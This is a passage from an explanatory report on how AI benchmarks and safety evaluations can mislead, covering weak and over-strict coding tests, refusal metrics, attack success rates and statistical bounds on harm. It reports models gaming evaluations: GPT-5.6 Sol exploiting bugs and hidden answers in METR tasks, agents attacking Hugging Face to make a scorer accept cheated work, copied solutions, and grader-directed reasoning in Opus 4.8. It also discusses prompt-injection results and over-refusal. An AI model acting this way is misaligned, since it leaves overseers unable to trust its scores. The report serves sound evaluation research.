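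Keeping only failed tests can also make an unchanged assistant appear to improve. Suppose the assistant has a 10% chance of failing each of 1,000 scenarios on any run. About 100 fail, and the shop saves them as a new suite. If it runs that suite again without changing the assistant, only about 10 will fail, so the failure rate appears to fall from 100% to 10%. To find out whether a repair worked, the shop should run both the old and new assistants on the saved tests several times.

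Failed tests are still worth keeping. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) recommends turning failures into reusable tests so that developers can check later versions for the same failures. But to estimate a rate, the shop needs a separate sample of tests that weren't chosen by their results.

Chrome for Developers recommends testing each release candidate on 1,000 random inputs from an unseen pool, because a team that adjusts its prompt every day to pass the same tests may end up with an application that works only on those tests. The guide suggests using a language model to write the pool, so the result estimates the failure rate on that model's requests, which may differ from those of real customers. If the pool contains families of related inputs, the team should base its confidence interval on whole families, much as *Who Gets Named* did with whole prompts.

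A grid can distort the failure rate too, because it may give rare situations as many tests as common ones. Suppose half the tests involve angry customers, who account for 5% of real conversations. If the assistant fails 8% of those tests and 1% of the others, the plain average is 4.5%. Weighting each group by its share of real conversations gives about 1.4%.

### Refreshing a suite

Replacing tests that have leaked into training data makes old and new scores hard to compare. If last year's assistant scored 80% on the old suite and this year's assistant scored 78% on the new one, the new assistant may be worse or the new tests may be harder.

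Testers can't always convert results between two versions of a suite by adding or subtracting a constant, because the scale may also change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined a revision by METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. For the seven models with results on both versions, a time twice another model's on the old version typically became about 2.3 times as long on the new one (95% interval about 2.0 to 2.6). Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, more than most revisions have.

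A common remedy is to keep some tests, called anchor items, the same in both versions. Suppose the shop keeps 400 unrelated tests in both suites. Last year's assistant passed 80% of them, and this year's passes 86%. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, so the assistant has probably improved and the new tests are harder.

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) use anchors with item response theory, the statistical model of ability and difficulty introduced earlier. They first estimate the properties of the original questions from many models' answers. When they add a dataset, they hold the old anchors' values fixed and estimate only the new ones, which keeps all results on one scale. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

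Most of that accuracy doesn't depend on the statistical model. On one suite, model rankings predicted from 100 anchors had a correlation of 0.94 with the full results, compared with 0.91 for 100 random questions. The advantage was larger with 25 questions (0.88 against 0.82). The method also needs answers from dozens of reference models, and about 100 for reliable results on that suite. A shop with two assistants would do better to run both on the new tests. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, add that the standard methods were designed for human testing, and that AI benchmark data often departs from those conditions.

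Evaluators can also add generated tests to such a scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed set of anchors to define a scale of difficulty for each category. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the anchors to measure well, the system generates items near the limit of that model's ability and places them on the same scale.

Anchors can leak too, and the risk grows the longer they are used. One precaution is to keep them from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a programme that NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on data that their developers can't access. The shop can also check for leaks with fresh tests of the same kind. If this year's assistant beats last year's by ten points on the anchors but the two score the same on the fresh tests, the anchors have probably leaked.

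## What the results show about capability

A genuine pass shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but a fail may be due to the prompt, the tools or the scorer. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, 2026) found such problems in tests in which agents try to repair security flaws in software. Success rates changed with the prompt and the available tools. Wrong permissions, timeouts and bugs in the testing software lowered some results and raised others.

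A pass is genuine only if the output is right and the model produced it by doing the task. Programming is the best-studied case because researchers can run a finished program on new tests. They have done this with thousands of AI-written programs that had already passed earlier tests. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 such studies. They call a patch, or change to a program's code, "plausible" if the program passes a given set of tests after the change. The patch is correct only if the program then does what it is supposed to do. For example, an agent might repair the shop's refund software so that it returns $240 for the broken chair but still miscalculates refunds on discounted orders.

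### Tests that are too weak

HumanEval, an early programming benchmark, has 164 short tasks. Each describes a function, and a program tests the model's code on fewer than ten inputs on average. In one task, the function has to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted them and then put them in a data structure that doesn't keep the order, but still passed all the tests.

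Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a system called EvalPlus to find such errors. It combines a generator model with rules in four steps:

1. ChatGPT receives the task's reference solution (a program that is supposed to be correct), a few existing test inputs and a request for difficult new ones. It writes about 30 "seed" inputs for each task.
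2. A program discards inputs that the function isn't meant to handle, such as a negative number where the task assumes a positive one. The researchers wrote these conditions by hand for 83 tasks.
3. A program picks a valid input at random and mutates it according to its data type. It might add 1 to a number, repeat part of a text or remove an item from a list. Valid results join the pool, and the program continues until it has up to about 1,000 new inputs.
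4. The reference solution and the target model's code both run on every input. If their outputs differ, the target model fails.

ChatGPT is useful in the first step because random changes rarely produce inputs with a required structure, such as palindromes. Using it for all the inputs would have been slow and expensive. The answer key comes from running the reference solution, so errors in the key can come from a faulty reference solution but not from a generator model.

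Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions and rewrote them. One was supposed to check whether a date was valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests revealed this.

The new version had an average of 764 tests per task, and nearly every model's score fell. GPT-4's dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%. Liu and colleagues also reported that the stronger tests corrected the ranking, since two open models now beat ChatGPT. But that result depends on how the models produced their answers:

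| Model | One answer per task, old and new tests | Many sampled answers, old and new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3%, 67.1% | 71.6%, 67.0% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2%, 64.6% | 61.6%, 54.5% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2%, 63.4% | 69.4%, 62.5% |

With one answer per task, WizardCoder's new lead over ChatGPT is two tasks out of 164. With sampled answers, the three models rank in the same order on both sets of tests. The drop in scores is therefore much better established than the change in ranking.

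Most of the extra tests were also redundant. Liu and colleagues selected about 16 per task, mainly by keeping those that had exposed other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this small set, close to its 76.2% on the full set.

### Weak tests in real software projects

HumanEval's functions are short and self-contained, while SWE-bench uses problems that people reported in real Python projects. The target model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a patch. A program then runs tests that should fail before the patch and pass after it, along with tests of features that the patch shouldn't affect. The people who fixed the original problem wrote these tests to check their own patch, so the tests can miss mistakes in a different one.

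*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find where new tests belonged in each project and to write them. If a model's patch and the original developers' patch behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case. In one task, a function had to handle missing values in two columns of data. The original test covered only rows in which both values were missing, so an agent's patch passed even though it crashed when only one was missing.

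UTBoost found weak tests in 36 tasks and 345 incorrect patches that had passed, 176 in the SWE-bench Lite subset and 169 in SWE-bench Verified, although some tasks belong to both subsets. Some of these patches had passed because the program that reads SWE-bench's test results from a log misread some entries, for instance when a test's name took up two lines. In SWE-bench Verified, the new generated tests exposed 92 incorrect patches and repairing the log reader exposed 79, with almost no overlap. Nearly half the errors there therefore came from the rule-based part of the scorer, and more tests would not have fixed them.

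The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on SWE-bench Verified, but the differences were small. The leader fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up.

A successor, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found far more errors. It first used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests never ran. It then used GPT-5 to write deliberately wrong patches that could still pass, followed by tests to reject them. The second step helps because a test can run a faulty line of code without checking its result. Covering more code lowered the average agent's score by only about one point more than the initial generated tests did. Adding tests that reject the wrong patches lowered it by a further three points.

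Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. The full set of new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. Under the new tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

A lower score doesn't prove that the new tests are better, because even absurd tests would lower the scores. As Wu and colleagues point out, if a patch has to pass every test, adding tests can never raise the number that pass. Judging the new tests requires checking whether the patches they reject are wrong.

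There is some evidence that the rejected patches are wrong. SWE-ABS examined 100 of them and assigned each to a type of error, most often faulty logic or an incomplete repair. It also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests that demanded details of the original developers' patch, and corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks would still have meant 1,683 rejections, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections. SWE-ABS calls 53 out of 500 a "false-negative rate", but the figure is the share of tasks whose tests needed correcting. The share of correct patches that the tests rejected remains unknown.

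PatchDiff, another audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, compared 877 passing patches with the original developers' patches and found suspicious differences in 260. People examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. This is a reason for caution, because different behaviour is evidence of an error only if the problem report makes clear which behaviour is right.

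### Tests that are too strict

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude tasks with unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which found that many unfair tests had survived. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

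In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests used a function named "get_annotation", which the problem report didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the problem report. For example, one report described a single problem, but the tests came from a patch that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

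The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests make models fail, so these tasks will contain more of them than the rest of the benchmark. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If the engineers were right, that is a minimum, since they didn't review the other 362 tasks. Those tasks probably contain few tests that reject correct solutions, because o3 solved them reliably, but they could contain many weak tests.

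If no model could fairly solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. A model can therefore pass an unfair test because it saw the answer in training.

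OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too, choosing the tasks to investigate in a different way. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks, including models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and this process identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

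The 30% figure is an estimate for the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%. Only the automatic filter checked the other 445 tasks, so the estimate will be too low if the filter missed many faults. The 30% also includes tasks whose tests are too weak. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

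SWE-ABS suggests that weak tests may be more common than OpenAI's audit found. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, its new tests lowered the average score by 16.5 points. OpenAI's audit may have missed some weak tests because its filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal an unfair test than a lenient one.

A benchmark can be too weak and too strict at the same time. Let c be the share of tasks that a model solves correctly, f the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and p the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The measured score is

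c(1 − f) + (1 − c)p.

Suppose the tests reject 15% of correct solutions (f) and accept 35% of incorrect ones (p). A model that solves 70% of the tasks scores 59.5% + 10.5% = 70%, because the two errors cancel. A model that solves 90% scores 76.5% + 3.5% = 80%, so its measured lead over the first model is 10 points instead of 20. Fixing only the tests that accept incorrect solutions would make the scores less accurate in this example, since the first model would then score 59.5%.

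### Passing without doing the task

A correct output doesn't always show that the model can do the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied the solutions from the projects' histories. The tests were right to pass the copied patches, which did repair the software, but the passes weren't evidence that the models could have written those patches themselves.

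The effect on a score can be very large. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model completes 50% of the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is different from how long the model itself spends working. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

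METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained hidden code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption about those attempts |
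|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done the task fairly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | It would have done as well as in its other attempts |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | It could have done the task fairly |

METR considers none of these reliable. The largest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure, and discarding attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

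A smaller example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 30 fairly, fails 20 and cheats on 50. The tester would report a success rate of 30% by counting the cheating attempts as failures, 60% by discarding them, and 80% by counting them as successes. Without the opportunity to cheat, the model might have solved anywhere from 30 to 80 tasks.

A better scorer could identify cheating more accurately, but it couldn't determine what the model would have done without cheating, because the attempt doesn't contain that information. How cheating should be scored also depends on what the score is meant to measure. Counting it as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how often the model will finish work within the rules, but it may greatly underestimate the most the model could do. Even 11.3 hours isn't a guaranteed minimum, since any cheating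 that METR missed still counts as success.

Testers can learn more by closing the loophole and running the task again. Changing the instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. In this case, METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, so its own test contributed little.

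Models can also target the scorer itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the incident for METR with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results.

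A score is hard to trust if the target model can influence the scorer. This problem is older than language models. Wu and colleagues recount that some early systems for repairing the programming language PHP ran their tests on the repaired version, so the software under test helped produce its own test results. A rule-based check is particularly easy to exploit if the target model can study it, because a trick that works once will work every time. The scorer should run where the target model can neither read nor change it. Even then, the tester has to look for copied answers.

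### The strongest and weakest claims

Hybrid scoring best supports claims about output that a program can run and compare, provided the tests are independent of the target model. For example, the EvalPlus results support the narrow claim that, for about three quarters of HumanEval's tasks, GPT-4 could write programs that matched a checked reference solution on hundreds of inputs. This claim assumes that GPT-4 wasn't remembering the solutions.

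Tests are not independent if the target model wrote them or used them while working. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents used model-generated tests to repair software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed those tests, but 50 of them failed separate tests that the agents hadn't seen. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed. After the agents revised their work to pass more of the generated tests, the number of patches that passed both kinds of test rose from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. But among patches that passed the generated tests, the share that failed the unseen ones also rose, from 22% to 25% for Claude and from 33% to 36% for GPT-4o. The generated tests helped the agents repair the software but became less reliable for measuring how well they had repaired it.

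Model-written tests also need checking before they can replace the tests people write. In SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues discuss, the best system's tests detected the original problem and accepted the original repair in 59.3% of tasks. Only 9.2% of tasks had tests that also accepted every correct patch in the benchmark's collection and rejected every incorrect one. This standard is demanding because each task has over 130 patches on average, and one mistake is enough to fail. The benchmark also relies on the original tests to label patches as correct or incorrect, and those tests have faults too.

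Claims about repairing real software are weaker because the tests cover only part of what a good repair requires. Le tested agents on 112 old bugs from 84 projects. The agents' patches often stopped the demonstrated fault but failed tests written by the projects' developers. Le concludes that models have become better at suppressing symptoms than at repairing software as its developers intended. That may be right, but OpenAI's audits showed that developers' tests can also reject sound repairs, so a person needs to examine some of the failures.

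Open-ended work, such as designing a new system or writing a strategy for the shop, is the hardest to score with a hybrid method because there is no reference solution to compare it with. A program can check only details such as a document's length or whether its sums are right. A model judge can assess the rest, but someone first has to decide what counts as good work. Even software developers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. Disagreement is likely to be greater about a business strategy, which nobody can test by running it.

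For this kind of work, OpenAI points to GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary for measuring real improvements in ability.

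## What the results show about safety

Many safety tests send a model harmful requests and report the share it refuses, but this refusal rate can differ a good deal from how often the model behaves safely. Anthropic's recommendations in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) define a safety evaluation more broadly, as a test of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

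### Refusal and safety

Conversations about suicide show the difference. Suppose a test contains 100 messages from people who mention suicidal thoughts. One model answers every message with "I can't discuss this" and gets a refusal rate of 100%. Another withholds information about methods but keeps talking and gives the number of a crisis line. A scorer that looks for refusals may fail all 100 of its replies. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that declining to engage with a person in crisis is itself a failure.

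In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models help with legitimate requests but withhold operational details that could enable harm. If an administrator asks how an intruder got into a shop's server, a good answer explains the weakness and how to fix it without supplying a working attack. A scorer that labels answers only as refusal or compliance has no category for that answer.

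In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test that counts helpful behaviour as well as harmful behaviour. In over 50,000 conversations, 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model variants. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. Depending on the model, the recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

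Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write a farewell note. Clinicians have a good understanding of how seven of the 14 behaviours affect a person in crisis. The other seven are exploratory, so it is harder to tell whether a change in them makes a model safer.

A model can do well on one such behaviour and badly on another. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to resources. A refusal rate would not show either result.

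Tests also need harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get the best score on a test with only harmful ones. Anthropic recommends measuring both kinds of failure and, in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, asks grant applicants to do the same. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 shows what a one-sided measure can miss. On a standard test of social bias, the model's bias scores were close to zero. But its accuracy on questions that the text did answer was 72%, down from 88% and 81% in earlier versions, and in nearly all its wrong answers the model said that the answer could not be determined.

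Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that pairs harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. The index is a mean of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The type of mean can matter a lot. If refusals had two thirds of the weight, a model that refused everything would score 67% with an ordinary average but 0% with a harmonic mean, which is zero when either rate is zero. Readers who can see both rates can apply their own weights.

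The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. A high score is therefore no evidence of how well a model handles bias or manipulation.

Refusal rates measured on single messages can miss failures that occur later in a conversation. Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth.

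### Comparing attack success rates

Developers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another, and researchers use them to argue that one attack is stronger than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons don't support the conclusions. In their example, a new attack succeeds 65% of the time against a system and an older attack succeeds 40% of the time. The argument has five steps:

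1. It is a fact that the new attack succeeded more often in these tests. To call it the better attack is to make a claim about attempts that nobody has run.
2. Such a claim concerns an underlying quantity, the probability that an attack of a given kind succeeds under given conditions. The observed rate is an estimate of that probability.
3. If comparing the two probabilities would not support the claim, comparing their estimates can't support it either. The researchers call this requirement "conceptual coherence".
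4. Each observed rate must also be an accurate measurement of its own probability. They call this "measurement validity".
5. Published comparisons often lack coherence, validity or both, so they often give no sound basis for ranking systems or attacks.

The researchers illustrate coherence with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the first figure is for two years and the second for three, adding more patients won't make the comparison fair. Even if both figures are for three years, the new treatment may have worse side effects, so a higher survival rate doesn't prove it is better overall.

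The number of attempts can cause the same problem in tests of attacks as the number of years. A one-shot rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A "Top-1" rate counts only whether the most promising of many sampled responses to each prompt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues measured both on 100 harmful prompts while varying the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The average one-shot rate hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the pattern across individual prompts changed greatly.

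Two systems with the same one-shot attack success rate can differ greatly in how well they resist an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose that on one system, 10 of the 100 prompts always succeed and the other 90 never do. The one-shot rate is 10%, and if the attacker tries each prompt 50 times, the share that succeed at least once is still 10%. Now suppose that on another system, every prompt succeeds one time in ten. The one-shot rate is again 10%, but after 50 independent attempts at each prompt, about 99.5% of the prompts will have succeeded at least once.

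Publications use different attempt limits. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from the security company Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% within 15 attacks would correspond to about 17% per attack. A reader who found 17% in one publication and 94.3% in another might not realise that both could describe the same model. The tracker uses the same limit for every model, which makes its comparison between them fairer.

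Attempts are only one of the conditions that need to match. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that testers specify a threat model with three parts: what counts as a success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and what resources and constraints apply. A specification can be precise and still have little to do with safety. In their deliberately absurd example, a response counts as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A program could measure the rate of such responses perfectly without measuring harm at all. They add that most studies of such attacks treat refusal as safety, which is a less obvious version of the same mistake.

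A comparison between two tests can be invalid even when they share a threat model. The judge that scores the replies approximates the tester's definition of harm, and the prompts sample the goals an attacker might have. If the judge makes more errors on one model's replies, as OpenAI's grader did with the two Claude models, the comparison is unfair even when the prompts are identical.

A comparison of models tested under different conditions can support some claims but not others. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers (separate programs that block harmful material). It chose these conditions to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model. The comparison is reasonable for that purpose, because someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out. It would be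 a poor comparison of how well the developers trained the models to refuse, because classifiers may have blocked some of the requests to the proprietary models.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, coherence and validity are together enough to make a comparison meaningful, and coherence is necessary. This standard is demanding, but a shop comparing two versions of its assistant can come close to it by keeping the test conditions the same and checking the scorer's errors on both versions.

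### What a clean result proves

A developer may also want to certify a single model after it produces no harmful outputs in a test. In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur, a researcher at the security firm APIsec, calculates how much such a result proves.

Suppose each of n independent trials has a probability p of producing a harmful output. The probability that none of them does is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. A model that produces a harmful output once in 1,000 trials has a 59.4% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of producing none across the whole set.

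The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate. Setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing, so a pass is good evidence against such rates. A rate of 0.1% is well below the bound, so a model with that rate usually passes.

To find out how far a clean result should change someone's opinion, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is an elevated pᵤ, and under the other, it is an acceptable pₛ. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

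Λ₀ = (1 − pᵤ)ⁿ / (1 − pₛ)ⁿ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds of an elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A clean result lowers these odds much more when the harm is common than when it is rare. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, then Λ₀ for 520 trials is 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77, and a 50% probability of the elevated rate falls to about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is about 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to about 7%.

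The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the elevated rate.

| Elevated harm rate | Clean trials needed to cut the odds of that rate tenfold | Clean trials needed so that a model with that rate passes less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
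| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Those odds would have to fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at an elevated rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000.

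Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical limit. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result within that limit can't even halve the odds. She doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, but if one is, she recommends other kinds of evidence instead of a larger benchmark.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. With 520 trials and an elevated rate of 1%, she finds that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. As she acknowledges, a single harmful output is also evidence for the lower rate in this case, because a model with a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, and one with a rate of 0.5% would produce two or three. For the same number of trials, a single harmful output counts against the model only if the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, and it outweighs a clean result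 only if that rate is below about 0.13%.

These comparisons concern how often harm occurs. Whether the model can produce a harmful output at all is a separate question, and a single reproduced failure is nearly enough to show that it can.

Showing that a new model is safer than its predecessor takes more trials than putting a bound on its harm rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%, so an unchanged score on a test of that size is poor evidence that a new safeguard failed.

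### Separating safe models from unsafe ones

The harm rate in a test depends on how hard the tester tries to provoke harm, so Kaur extends the formula to attacks of any kind. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. When the procedure fails n independent times, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

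Kaur uses invented values to show how this works:

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Fall in the odds that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 times |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | None |

In the first row, a failed campaign is informative because it is unusual for an unsafe model and normal for an acceptable one. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. In the second row, five failures provide less evidence than one failure in the first. In the third, the attack works equally well against both kinds of model, so its failure doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have.

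The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three rows, so that rate alone doesn't show how useful a procedure is. A poor scoring rule, such as Garak's rule that any code counts as a successful attack, can produce results like those in the third row.

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability or tendency. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the results. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. Gupta and colleagues' validation of Bloom was a similar check on a small scale. The estimate of q₁ will be too high if the real target recognises a test that the control does not.

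The formula uses the number of independent attempts, and an adaptive campaign is one attempt however many messages it contains. Suppose an expert sends the refund assistant 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, and never obtains an unapproved refund. This is one trial, so the upper bound on the probability that a campaign succeeds is 95%. Treating the messages as 100 trials would wrongly put the upper bound on the harm rate at about 3%. To get a second trial, the shop has to start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. The single campaign may still be good evidence, but only if the shop knows that such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe assistants and rarely against safe ones.

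### What the calculation assumes

Kaur's figures assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

They also hold only for a fixed scorer, because the scorer determines which outputs count as harmful. A stricter scorer raises the measured harm rate of the same model. A scorer that misses harm makes a clean result more likely. If it catches only 70% of harmful outputs, a model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 will pass AdvBench about 69% of the time instead of 59%.

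The harm rates are also assumptions. Kaur chose 1% as a plausible rate for a leading model because developers publish few estimates, and she cautions that percentages such as 22.6% depend on this choice. We can be more confident in her broader conclusion that public benchmarks of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts are large enough for harm rates near 1 in 100 but too small for rates near 1 in 10,000.

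Finally, the test inputs have to resemble actual use. An upper bound from English tests would not apply to customers who write in Portuguese, however many tests the shop ran.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 messages from real users. On a common measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another but about 0.06 with the real messages, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never intended them to. They may be more like real attackers' messages, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

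### The verdict on Claude Opus 4.8

A system card combines many tests into an overall judgement. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 rates the risk from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Part of the evidence is an automated audit of about 2,600 sessions, in which one model probed Opus 4.8 and another scored the results. One critic praises the card's openness and doesn't claim that the model is unsafe, but argues that the card states some conclusions more confidently than its methods justify.

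The critic first worries that written reasoning may show only part of what a model is doing. During reinforcement learning, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task in about 0.1% of episodes. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity, it found signs of such reasoning in about 0.5% of sampled episodes, and signs of any awareness of a grader in about 5%. The fairer comparison is between 0.1% and 0.5%, though it is still rough because Anthropic considers some of the episodes in the 0.5% benign.

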